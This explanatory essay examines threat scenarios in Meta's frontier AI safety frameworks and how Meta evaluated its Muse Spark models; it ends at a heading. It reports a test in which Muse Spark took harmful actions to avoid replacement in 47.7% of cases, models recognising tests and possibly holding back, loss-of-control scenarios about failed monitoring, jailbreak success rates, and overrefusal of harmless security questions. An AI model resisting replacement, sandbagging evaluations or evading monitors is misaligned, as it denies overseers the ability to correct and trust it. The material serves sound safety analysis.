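# Threat scenarios in frontier AI safety frameworks

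## What a threat scenario is

A threat scenario describes events that may be enough to cause a catastrophe, including the actors, their means and the setting. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) use threat scenarios to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release as it stands. The term comes from computer security. Meta built its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 around threat scenarios. Under that framework, a model's risk level depends on how far the model would enable any scenario on a published list (Meta, 2025). Meta kept this design in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first document in April 2026.

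In scenario TS.3.1 on the 2025 list, Meta describes the automation of long-running scams from start to finish. Its example is "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before persuading them to put their savings into a fake investment. In the scenario, AI grooms the victim, evades the systems meant to stop it, coordinates the deception across several platforms and moves the money, all for much less than criminals pay for such services on the black market.

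Meta links this threat scenario to a catastrophic outcome, a set of enabling capabilities and an evaluation. The outcome is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" from scams at scale, and the scenario, the automated scam, is a route to it. A model could carry out the scenario only if it had certain enabling capabilities. For TS.3.1, Meta gives as an example the ability to complete whole tasks unaided when they require planning over many steps, reading user interfaces and operating software tools. Meta's testers first check whether a model has the enabling capabilities and performs well enough on them. If it does, they test further to find out whether the model could carry out the scenario. Otherwise, training continues and they keep monitoring the model.

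Meta works out the chain backwards, starting with the harm and ending with the test. A model could use the same planning ability to run a scam or book a holiday, so a high score on that ability matters here only because somebody has traced a path from it to a large loss.

### Frameworks, thresholds and the Seoul commitments

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer explains how it will look for severe risks in its models and what it will do when it finds them. The key part of the policy is the threshold, a level of risk, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict access, or stop.

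*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A capability threshold specifies abilities that matter to a threat scenario. A risk threshold puts a figure on the likelihood or severity of harm. A compute threshold measures the processing power used in training, as a rough early guide to what the model will be able to do. An outcome-based threshold is built on threat scenarios themselves. Meta's thresholds are outcome-based, though it confusingly calls its three levels (critical, high and moderate) "risk thresholds" and attaches no probability to them. Capability thresholds, as the Forum defines them, also refer to threat scenarios, so other developers have a use for scenarios too, but Meta defines the limit itself in terms of them.

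Meta wrote its framework to fulfil a voluntary commitment. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Meta and fifteen other companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them. Companies could base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, so long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. They also promised to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. A list of threat scenarios is a fairly direct way to supply such examples.

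The *Frontier AI Framework* bears the date 3 February 2025, a week before the French summit opened. By December of that year four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve developers with a published policy. (METR is a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models.)

### Scenario, threat model, threat modelling, outcome

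Writers in this field often blur four closely related terms. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what means and against what. For fraud, it might describe organised groups with access to a capable model, who use persuasion and online payments to defraud private savers. That one threat model covers many threat scenarios, such as the slow investment scam in TS.3.1 or a wave of calls in the cloned voices of relatives.

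Threat scenarios come from an exercise called threat modelling. Meta holds workshops where its own specialists, and outside ones where it sees a need, look for new catastrophic outcomes and for causal pathways that could lead to them. If the participants find a new outcome or scenario, Meta designs new tests for it. The company also planned to run such an exercise for any model it expected to go well beyond the current frontier.

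A catastrophic outcome is the harm that a threat scenario could lead to. In both versions of its framework, Meta reserves the term for large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity that could plausibly result directly from access to frontier AI. A scenario can therefore occur without its catastrophic outcome. For example, a gang might fully automate its scams but cause no widespread damage because banks block the transfers or people learn to recognise the scams.

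In 2025 Meta left it unclear how a scenario relates to the outcome, because it made two different claims. It called its scenarios "potentially sufficient" to realise the outcome, and a model that can perform a sufficient step is dangerous. It also called each scenario an essential part of the complete pathway, which would mean that a model unable to perform it is safe with respect to that outcome. Meta relied on the second claim when it argued that a model which fails at the scenario cannot be used to realise the outcome. That inference holds only if every route to the harm includes a step that somebody has listed, and threat modelling can make this likely but can hardly prove it. In its 2026 text, Meta no longer describes scenarios as one essential part. It says that they aim to simulate the pathway from end to end, and it concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated all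 of them.

### The older meaning in computer security

Security specialists used the term long before AI developers did. The standard American definition is in the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in September 2012. The guide defines a threat scenario as a set of separate threat events that come from one or more identified sources, follow one another in time, and end in harm. The definition in NIST's glossary is slightly looser. It requires only that the events be "partially ordered in time", so some may happen at the same time or in either order. It also gives "threat campaign" as a synonym.

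The order matters because weaknesses depend on one another. Suppose an intruder tricks an employee into giving up a password, logs in with it, finds an outdated server, and copies the customer database from it. An analyst who rated each weakness separately might consider the server a minor risk because outsiders cannot reach it, but it becomes serious once an intruder has a password. NIST recommends scenarios because some vulnerabilities cannot be exploited until an attacker has exploited others, and analysing them together is more useful than analysing each one alone. NIST adds that a scenario takes the form of a story, which helps explain a risk to other people.

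Two features of NIST's older usage are relevant to Meta's. First, a threat source can be human error, failing equipment or a natural disaster as well as an enemy, so the same server can go offline through a deliberate attack or a power cut. Second, NIST treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and a scenario helps an organisation estimate both for its own systems. Meta takes the scenario as given and assesses how much one tool, the model, would add to it, which doesn't establish how likely anyone is to try.

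### Meta's two definitions

Meta wrote in the glossary of its first framework that threat scenarios describe "how different threat actors might achieve a catastrophic outcome". Every scenario centres on an actor with bad intentions, and it might specify the tasks they would use the model for, the capabilities they would exploit, or the other tools involved.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected in its commentary *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that Meta's framework dealt only with misuse. Experts were predicting that 2025 would bring AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, and the Center found it strange that Meta had not considered how agents could lead to catastrophe.

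Meta's April 2026 definition allows for such cases. It defines threat scenarios as real-world events that may be sufficient to produce a catastrophic outcome. Their elements include the enabling capabilities, the deployment context and, "as relevant", the threat actors. A scenario can therefore unfold without a human adversary, which brings Meta's usage closer to NIST's. Meta needed the change because the new list includes loss of control, which it defines as a situation where people can no longer steer, alter, confine or switch off AI systems that could have major effects in the world, and have no practical way to regain control.

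The change log dates the second version to 7 April 2026 and records the new name. Meta announced this version the next day, together with a safety report on its model Muse Spark. Version 2 also changed the main test of a model's role in a scenario from whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to it. This version still appears to be current as of early October 2026. Meta has committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so the next review would be due by April 2027.

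### The two lists

The 2025 list has six catastrophic outcomes and eight threat scenarios, all in two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. The 2026 list has eight outcomes and twelve scenarios. In Meta's labels, CB stands for chemical and biological. Scenario numbers restart in each domain, so the TS.3.1 under CB 3 is a different scenario from the TS.3.1 about scams.

| Outcome | Scenarios in the 2025 framework | Scenarios in the 2026 framework |
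|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: compromise of an organisation's network | One: fully automated attack on a network with state-of-the-art protection | One: much cheaper or faster attack on a network with typical protection, causing mass casualties or significant financial loss |
| Cyber 2: exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software | One: automated discovery and use of flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find | One: much the same, with a new cost comparison |
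| Cyber 3: large-scale fraud | One: end-to-end automation of long-running scams | One: greatly scaled scams; the outcome now includes extortion |
| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact weapons to actors of low or moderate skill | Two: small groups master complex workflows; small groups carry out laboratory work reliably | Two: small groups master complex workflows; small groups increase the impact of otherwise minor attacks |
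| CB 2: spread of high-impact weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled actors | Two: a well-resourced group produces a biological agent at scale; such a group improves a lesser agent | Two: much the same, with chemical agents added |
| CB 3: high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | One: a group with extensive resources develops a new agent faster | One: the same |
| Loss of Control 1: loss of the ability to evaluate safety before deployment | None | Two: failures of pre-deployment evaluation |
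| Loss of Control 2: loss of the ability to monitor AI in operation | None | Two: failures of monitoring |
| **Total** | **Six outcomes, eight scenarios** | **Eight outcomes, twelve scenarios** |

The 2026 framework keeps all six of the original outcomes in some form, and most of the rewriting is in cybersecurity. In 2025 the first two cyber outcomes were technical events, a break-in and the exploitation of a flaw, with no stated loss to anyone. Each cyber outcome is now tied to large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The target in Cyber 1 is also less well defended. It is now a network with the security usual for its kind, rather than one with every update installed and the best available defences. The 2026 framework also no longer uses the black market as its benchmark for cost, and instead makes the comparison with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

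The loss-of-control entries differ from the rest because their "outcomes" are breakdowns in human control of AI systems, which occur before anyone is harmed. Meta reasons that many paths to disaster pass through the same few breakdowns, which it can test for, whereas many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee. It assumes that once a system stopped performing as intended, catastrophic harm would follow sooner or later. I think this is a reasonable way to make the subject measurable, but it leaves the final harm as an assumption, whereas the entries in other domains describe it.

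In both versions, Meta lists these scenarios but withholds their full steps and the full set of enabling capabilities, saying that it is still working out how to balance transparency against security. Meta may well have the ordered sequence of events that NIST's definition of a scenario requires, but outsiders cannot check this from the published list.

### How an outcome gets onto the list

Meta admits an outcome only if it meets four criteria, whose names are the same in both versions.

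- **Plausible:** it must be possible to identify a causal pathway to the outcome and to define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with existing tools and resources.
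- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the catastrophic effects at once, or the effects would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The first criterion depends on both the danger itself and the state of testing, so a real danger fails it if nobody yet knows how to simulate it. In 2026 Meta placed several risks in a separate category of emerging outcomes, which need research before Meta can measure them rigorously. They include harm from AI that operates drones or other physical machinery. They also include radiological and nuclear risks, for which Meta considers access to materials a stronger bottleneck than expert knowledge.

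Whether an outcome counts as "net new" depends heavily on the words "as described". Pig butchering is an existing crime that needs no AI, so fraud as such would fail the criterion, although fraud at a much greater scale or a fraction of the present cost can pass. Under the first wording, "existing tools" could be read to include AI models already on the market, so an outcome might have dropped off the list as soon as any released model made it achievable. Meta closed this gap in 2026 by revising the criterion to compare the outcome with what people can do without general-purpose AI.

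The fourth criterion excludes slow harms and harms that society could partly repair. Meta acknowledges that some of these are catastrophic and says it handles them through other safety processes. Some scenarios on Meta's own list fit the criterion better than others. A loss of control that people cannot feasibly reverse meets the "irremediable" half almost by definition. Scams fit less clearly, because the losses build up victim by victim over months and the authorities can sometimes recover the money. Meta does not explain how Cyber 3, its scam scenario, qualifies.

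## When a model counts as enabling a scenario

Meta has to decide how much a model must add to a listed threat scenario before the company holds the model back. In April 2026, it changed the threshold for its highest risk level from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute". A model can now reach that level by adding less to a scenario, but the consequences of reaching it are also less strict.

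### The 2025 rule

Meta's first framework sorted models into three risk levels. A model was critical risk if it would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment setting. Meta would then stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. A model was high risk if it gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario, meaning it made people much better at the key tasks, but did not enable them to carry the scenario out. Meta would not release such a model, and only a core research team could use it until mitigations reduced the risk to moderate. A model that gave no significant uplift was moderate risk, and Meta could release it.

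In the scam scenario, a model that writes persuasive messages in forty languages but loses track of each victim after a few days would probably be rated high risk. A model that runs the whole scam unaided, far more cheaply than criminals could by any other means, would be rated critical unless Meta found a way to mitigate the risk. A model that helps a scammer no more than a search engine does would be rated moderate.

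Meta did not quantify any of this. It said that evaluation science could not yet measure uplift definitively, so experts would weigh the evidence and senior managers would approve the result.

Read literally, the levels also leave gaps. Suppose a model enables a scenario that another company's model also enables. It isn't critical, because it doesn't enable the scenario uniquely, but it isn't high either, because a high model must not enable any scenario. A model that uniquely enables a scenario whose risk Meta can mitigate also fits neither level. Meta may have meant both models to count as high until it had mitigated the risk, but it did not say so, and other passages make unique enabling sufficient for the critical level without mentioning mitigation.

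The mitigation clause gives the developer a lot of leeway. Some early readers pointed out that a company could avoid ever having to stop by narrowing the planned deployment, or by showing that some safeguard would work, even if it made the model much less useful.

### The way back down from critical

Stopping was not necessarily final, because something else might still block the catastrophic outcome. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and go through four steps:

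1. Apply mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate, as far as possible.
2. Run a threat modelling exercise to find out whether other barriers to the catastrophic outcome exist.
3. If they do, add new threat scenarios for those barriers to the framework, test the model again and assign it to the appropriate level.
4. If they do not, keep looking for mitigations and leave development stopped until adequate ones turn up.

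At the third step, the model's risk level could drop to high. For example, a model might be able to run scams from start to finish, but the threat modelling might show that losses would stay small because scammers cannot get enough accounts past the banks' identity checks. Meta would then add a scenario about defeating those checks. If the model could not defeat them, Meta could resume development but not release the model.

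This makes sense if every path to the harm runs through the barrier Meta has found. But the rule let the company extend its list of scenarios just when one of its models had met an existing scenario, and Meta did not require anyone outside the company to agree that the new barrier was real. The old scenario would also have to stop counting as "potentially sufficient" for the outcome, since a model that still enabled a sufficient scenario could not be rated high. Meta did not explain how that would happen. The 2026 framework no longer includes these steps.

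### Two equal models, a week apart

Meta's 2025 glossary defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome and set the critical level at a scenario that "would not occur without this particular model". The Center for AI Policy asked whether, if a second model could do the same thing, neither would count as unique.

Suppose a rival releases a model one Monday and Meta plans to release an equally able one the next Monday. A criminal group with a fixed budget wants to automate a large investment scam, and earlier AI models were no help with it. The figures below are invented.

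| What the group can use | Its chance of success (invented) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2% |
| The rival's model | 30% |
| Meta's new model | 30% |

If the rival had applied Meta's 2025 rule before its own release, it would have compared 30% with 2%, a gain of 28 percentage points. That is enough for a high rating and perhaps a critical one. A week later, Meta would compare 30% with 30%. The scam would be just as likely without Meta's model, so the model is not unique and gives the group no uplift over what it already has. On that reading, the model is moderate and Meta can release it. The two identical models get different ratings because one came out first.

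One argument for this is that withholding Meta's model would deprive honest users of it without making anyone safer, because the group would use the rival's model and the group's chance would stay at 30%.

But this argument depends on the rival's model being available on the same terms. Suppose the rival offers its model only through a website, with safeguards that cut the group's chance to 5%, while Meta publishes its model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run and alter it. Meta's release then adds 25 points, even though the two models are equally capable. The rival can also add safeguards later or withdraw its model, whereas Meta cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If each company expects the other to release, each can treat its own model as harmless, and together they raise the group's chance from 2% to 30% without either breaking the rule.

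The 2025 framework might not have covered the second model. In one passage, Meta applied the framework to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed them. A model that only matched the rival's would have fallen outside the glossary definition.

### Other objections to the wording

The Center also asked whether a model would still count as unique if it helped someone design a biological weapon that a small group of human experts could design unaided. Meta's text partly answers this, because its scenarios specify the actor. The experts' ability doesn't show that a small cell with little training could do the same, so a model could still be unique for that cell.

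The Center's other objection was to a requirement that a model have "all" of the enabling capabilities for a scenario. It argued that a model that helped with only one important step would escape some mitigations. This is right about the critical level but less clearly right about the high level, which Meta defined as a large improvement on key tasks. Help with one important step could meet that definition. The weakness is in the order of testing, because only a model with the full set of capabilities was certain to go on to the second round. A model that could win victims' trust but could not move money might not have reached the second round, even though it could have helped a gang that already had its own money launderers.

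Some readers doubted that high and critical were different levels at all, because every high model would also count as critical. An outcome can count as net new because of its cost alone, and almost any uplift makes something possible at a lower cost than before. If a scam operation costs $100,000 without a model and $60,000 with it, the model gives uplift, and it also uniquely enables the operation for a gang with $70,000. (These figures are invented too.)

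The two levels, uplift and enabling, are distinct only if Meta sets the target in advance. If the scenario were a scam operation costing less than $10,000, a model that cut the cost to $60,000 would give uplift without enabling the scenario. Meta's published scenarios give no such figure, only phrases such as "significantly less" than the black-market price or "in short amount of time", so the objection holds against the published text.

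Critics also thought that Meta set the bar for cyberattacks very high in 2025, when its first cyber scenario was an attack on a network with state-of-the-art protection. Many organisations are much easier to break into, and a model could automate attacks on them without enabling Meta's scenario. Meta might still have rated such a model as high risk if it judged that the same skills gave significant uplift towards the harder attack, so the objection applies mainly to the critical level.

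Meta defended its approach as a way to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". It wanted to assess whether a model would enable harm, without holding back models that do a lot of good and pose no catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) links the "uniquely enable" test to the same concern, that frontier models are dual-use, meaning the same abilities serve good and harmful ends.

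This is a good reason to ask for a path from a capability to a harm, but it does not justify the word "uniquely". A company can require a complete path and still count its model as dangerous when a rival's model would serve equally well. In its 2026 revision, Meta separated the two requirements by keeping its focus on outcomes while no longer using uniqueness as the main test.

### What Meta changed in April 2026

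The change log at the end of the 2026 framework records both a new standard and new instructions for each level.

| Level | Test in 2025 | Instruction in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Instruction in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
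| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Deploy |

Most of the changes to the tests make the rule stricter. Meta defines a model that substantially contributes as "a material factor" in an outcome, which need not be an indispensable one. Meta also dropped the sentence about a scenario that would not occur without the particular model, and replaced "would" with "could", so testers no longer have to conclude that the model will make the difference. A model that enables a scenario now fits the high level even if other models could also enable it, which closes one of the gaps in the old rule.

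Meta also extended the critical level to cover dangers that arise before deployment. During training, for example, someone might steal a model's weights, or the model might act on its own inside the company. The 2025 levels dealt mainly with what people could do with a finished model.

It is harder to say how much stricter the new test is for the high level. According to the change log, "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for both upper levels, but in 2025 the high level was based on significant uplift. So Meta replaced one undefined amount with another at that level, although it now gives pass marks for some tests.

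Meta's new definition of frontier AI also covers more models. It includes any model reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the framework's risk areas, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. In the worked example, Meta's model would therefore count as frontier AI even if it only matched the rival's.

The instructions for each level, by contrast, have become less strict. Meta is no longer required to stop development at the critical level or withhold a model at the high level, and according to the change log, it can now proceed at every level with sufficient mitigations. The practical difference is smaller than it appears, because in 2025 Meta could also release a high-level model once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. The 2026 framework still allows further development of a critical-level model only if risk assessments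 are complete and safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

Even so, Meta has given up some firm commitments. In 2025 it promised to pause development while it investigated a model that seemed to be critical. It also promised to limit access to a small number of experts for a critical model and a core research team for a high one. In 2026 it promised "heightened access controls" without saying who would keep access. The 2026 summary table also allows development of a critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is vaguer than the condition in the main text.

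Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the framework, calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous". This is a fair description of the tests, but the post does not mention that Meta had removed the instruction to stop.

"Uniquely enable" remains in the second half of the critical test, where it has less effect than before. Suppose that Meta cannot mitigate the risk from a model that enables a scenario. The model is critical if it uniquely enables the scenario, but may be only high if a rival's model can do the same. At both levels, Meta can deploy the model only after mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, which we have assumed it cannot achieve. Uniqueness therefore no longer affects whether Meta may release the model. It can affect only how tightly Meta guards the model and whether development continues.

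### Compared with what?

To judge whether a model contributes to a scenario, Meta needs a baseline for what people could do without the model. The 2026 framework contains more than one. For the net-new criterion, Meta now excludes general-purpose AI from the baseline. But the framework defines an uplift study as an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't but have "existing resources", which include textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

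In its cyber scenarios, Meta compares costs with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Its glossary defines frontier AI as a model that Meta itself is developing for deployment, so by that definition the baseline includes rivals' models, even though the phrase sounds as if it excludes all advanced AI.

In the worked case, the result depends on these choices. Compared with a world without AI, Meta's new model adds 28 percentage points to the group's chance of success. In an uplift study where the control group could use the rival's model, Meta's model would add nothing. The new standard leaves the result open because Meta does not specify the baseline for judging whether a model is a "material factor". In ordinary usage, a getaway car is a material factor in a robbery even if the robbers could have stolen another one. On that reading, Meta's model would be rated high. If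 Meta measured the contribution only by the kind of uplift study it defines, the model could still be rated moderate.

A baseline that includes existing AI also rises with every release. Suppose, again with invented figures, that successive models raise the group's chance of success from 2% to 10%, then 18%, 26% and 34%, and that Meta regards a gain of 10 points as substantial. Each model adds only 8 points over the one before, so none of them counts, even though the second is 16 points above the original 2%.

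Comparing a model with existing AI estimates what its release alone would change, provided that the control group gets other companies' models as the public can use them, with their safeguards on. Comparing it with no AI shows how far the whole series of releases has raised the danger. A company that made only the first comparison could miss a large increase made up of small steps.

In practice, Meta has not treated equally capable rival models as a reason to lower its ratings. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) is the closest real counterpart to the worked case. On tests of practical biological knowledge, Muse Spark performed about as well as other frontier models and well above human experts. Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological scenario if deployed without safeguards, so it rated the risk without them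 as high. It then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

The next release is a clearer example. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) ranks the model mid-field, behind several rivals, on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Meta still could not rule out the high level for cybersecurity and adopted that rating as a precaution, partly because outside developers would now be able to connect the model to their own tools. A model that trails its competitors is hardly unique, so under the 2025 wording Meta could have argued that it gave criminals little they did not already have.

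Meta also says in the July report that it defines the high level "in terms of model capabilities". It seems to count a model as high if the model is capable enough to matter in a scenario, whatever else is on the market, and to assume that it is unless the tests show otherwise. On this reading, the worked case gets the cautious result, and both models would be high whichever was released first.

But the published framework does not commit Meta to this reading. A high rating also had relatively minor consequences for Meta in both cases, because it judged its safeguards good enough and released the models anyway. A harder case would arise if Meta could not make a model safe enough to release and a rival was already selling an equivalent one. Meta would then have a strong commercial reason to count the rival's model as part of the baseline, and the definition of an uplift study would allow this.

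## How a model is tested against a scenario

Because no one can test a threat scenario by carrying it out, Meta tests the abilities a model would need for it and infers from the scores how much the model could contribute to a real case. The rating's reliability depends on the tests and the inference, and both have problems.

### Cheap tests first

Meta starts with relatively simple tests, which it says are "designed to validate the absence of risk". If a model does badly at the abilities a scenario requires, Meta concludes that it could not contribute much to that scenario and rates its risk moderate or lower. A good score means only that the simple tests can't rule out danger. Meta then moves on to more realistic tasks, red-teaming (in which specialists try to get harmful help out of the model) or uplift studies.

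This approach works only if the model performs as well as it can, because testers could mistake a refusal for inability. Meta therefore tests versions without safeguards, including a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse, and gives them suitable tools and plenty of computing time. If it plans to release the weights, it also trains the model further on the dangerous subject, since an attacker could do the same.

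A model might also recognise a test and hold back. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark showed the highest rate of such awareness it had observed. Meta found almost no sign of it in its own tests of dangerous capabilities, but conceded that a sophisticated enough model could make the evaluation look credible. Tests of how a model tends to behave are more vulnerable to this problem. In one test, an AI agent can take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, just under the 50% ceiling that Meta gives as an example in its framework. Its successor did so in 1.1%, but Meta found that it remarked on being tested about 79% of the time, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

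### The gate in cybersecurity

Meta's most detailed pass marks are for cyberattacks. The first stage uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine and retrieves hidden text. Meta counts a challenge as simple if it has one target, minimal defences and few steps.

The score is pass@10, the probability that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts, averaged over the challenges in a set. If a model scores below 75% in every category of simple challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower and can stop testing. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it before running harder tests.

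Pass@10, the chance that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten attempts, can be high even for an unreliable model. A model with a 13% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. The measure is sensible for a first screen, because an attacker can usually try again.

The harder tests include breaking into a network of several machines with standard defences, automating a single step that currently holds attackers back, and finding and exploiting a serious flaw in real software. Meta says a high rating requires "reliable and consistent success" on such tasks. Yet its first example of a high result is a model that completes at least one realistic network attack within ten attempts without setting off an alarm. That would include a model that succeeded only once in ten attempts, which is hardly reliable.

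### Muse Spark: high in biology, moderate in cyber

In April 2026, Meta rated Muse Spark moderate for cybersecurity. The model's headline score on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, was 65.4%. This is its pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. Meta also reports a pass@10 of 79.0% and a single-attempt score of 84.4% in the forensics category, so the model had cleared the 75% gate. The moderate rating must therefore rest on the harder tests.

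The most demanding of these was CyScenarioBench, a set of ten attacks that each require a model to move through several connected machines. Muse Spark completed none of them in 20 attempts at each. It could survey a network and sometimes break into the first machine, but could not move on to the others.

Irregular, the security company that built this benchmark, ran it independently with its own software for getting the most out of the model. Its *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports Meta's verdict, concluding that the model "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape". This is useful evidence because Meta did not run the tests alone, but Irregular published it to announce that it had started working with Meta, so it is a partner's assessment rather than an audit. One result is also hard to reconcile with Meta's. Irregular says that Muse Spark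 solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks testing isolated skills, whereas Meta's report shows only one hard challenge solved out of twelve, in a set that includes the full attacks. The two companies may have graded difficulty differently.

Meta based its high rating for chemical and biological weapons partly on Muse Spark's scores on written questions about laboratory problems. Because such knowledge has many legitimate uses, Meta also worked with Faculty, one of its outside consultants, on 44 tasks that represent bottlenecks for an attacker. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70%.

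| Type of bottleneck | Muse Spark: tasks at least "possibly enabling" | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta rated Muse Spark high even though a model that anyone can download did about as well. A second group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers.

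These scores could be too low or too high. Meta ran the tasks without internet access or other tools, so the deployed model might do better. But the experts could not agree on what counted as a critical failure, and Meta left such failures out of the published results. A set of instructions can earn 70% of the points and still be useless because of one mistake. Meta was testing whether it could rule out a serious contribution, so a high rating was the cautious choice.

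### Why the cyber rating changed in July

Three months later, Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity. Muse Spark 1.1 had improved on every main test, but by different amounts.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, pass@1 | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Cybench, pass@10 | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| CyberGym: reproduce a described flaw in real software, one submission | 43.5% | 59.0% |
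| Isolated attack skills: solved at least once in 20 attempts | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| CyScenarioBench: average success per attempt | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The 92.9% on Cybench was not decisive, because the earlier model had also cleared that gate. The 0.5% on CyScenarioBench represents one success in 200 attempts, in which the model tried each of ten attacks 20 times. Meta's example requires one completed attack within ten attempts. Ten tries picked at random from the 20 at the completed attack would include the success half the time, so the model has roughly an even chance of meeting that requirement. The example also requires the attack to avoid detection, and Meta does not say whether the successful attempt did.

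Another possible trigger is ExploitGym, in which a model must write a working attack for a known flaw. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 5 of 869 tasks within two hours. Meta's second example of a high result is a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. One of the five might qualify because the tasks involve widely used software, including the Linux kernel, though the scenario itself also requires the model to find the flaw.

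Meta presents the rating as a precaution and does not say that either result decided it, but elsewhere in the report it says that the model "demonstrated" capabilities at the high level. Calling the rating a precaution fits the published results better. The model got further into the attacks than its predecessor, reaching a second machine or a later stage in four of the ten scenarios where the older model had reached none, but it was still far from reliable.

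### What the safeguards have to achieve

Once Meta has rated a model's risk as high, it has to show that safeguards bring the risk back down. In its example for biology, the system must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology. That rate must stay at or above 40% under every attack in a standard collection of jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request to get around safeguards).

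Meta's systems refused far more often than required. Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the prompts, and more than 90% under each of five standard jailbreaks. Muse Spark 1.1 refused 97.7%, or 96.8% under attack. The required rates are low enough that a system just meeting them could give unsafe answers to about 100 of the 501 prompts, and to about 300 under attack. Meta says it may raise the required rates for riskier models or deployments.

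These biology tests also used jailbreaks fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt. On a broader set of forbidden requests, attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. That test covered other subjects and left out the safeguards around the model, so the figure does not apply to biology, but the result suggests that fixed attacks are too easy a test. Meta said it planned to look into adaptive attacks for biology too.

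For cybersecurity, Meta requires "consistent" refusal but sets no numerical threshold. It tested Muse Spark 1.1 with adaptive attacks on 254 requests for serious help, counting an attack as successful if any of three answers broke the rules. With all safeguards on, attackers succeeded 3.9% of the time when they could rewrite both the user's request and the developer's instructions. These safeguards also block legitimate work. The system refused 11.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions in chat, compared with 2.2% or less for the rival models Meta tested.

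### A trial with people in a laboratory

Several of the biological scenarios are about what people can do with a model's help, but all of these tests measure the model's capabilities. Hong and colleagues tested the effect on people more directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Slightly fewer of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%, compared with 6.6% of those without), a difference of about one person.

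This is close to a direct test of TS.1.2 on Meta's 2025 list, in which small groups with limited skills learn to carry out laboratory work reliably. Meta replaced that scenario in 2026, but the new list still includes small groups succeeding at complex workflows. The result is a reason for caution about written tests, because a model can answer questions about a failed experiment better than a virologist and still not enable a beginner to do the experiment.

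But so few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. The models were also older than Muse Spark, and a trained group might get more out of them than novices did. This result would not have been enough to clear a model under Meta's standard, which is whether it can rule out a substantial contribution.

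### What a failed test can prove

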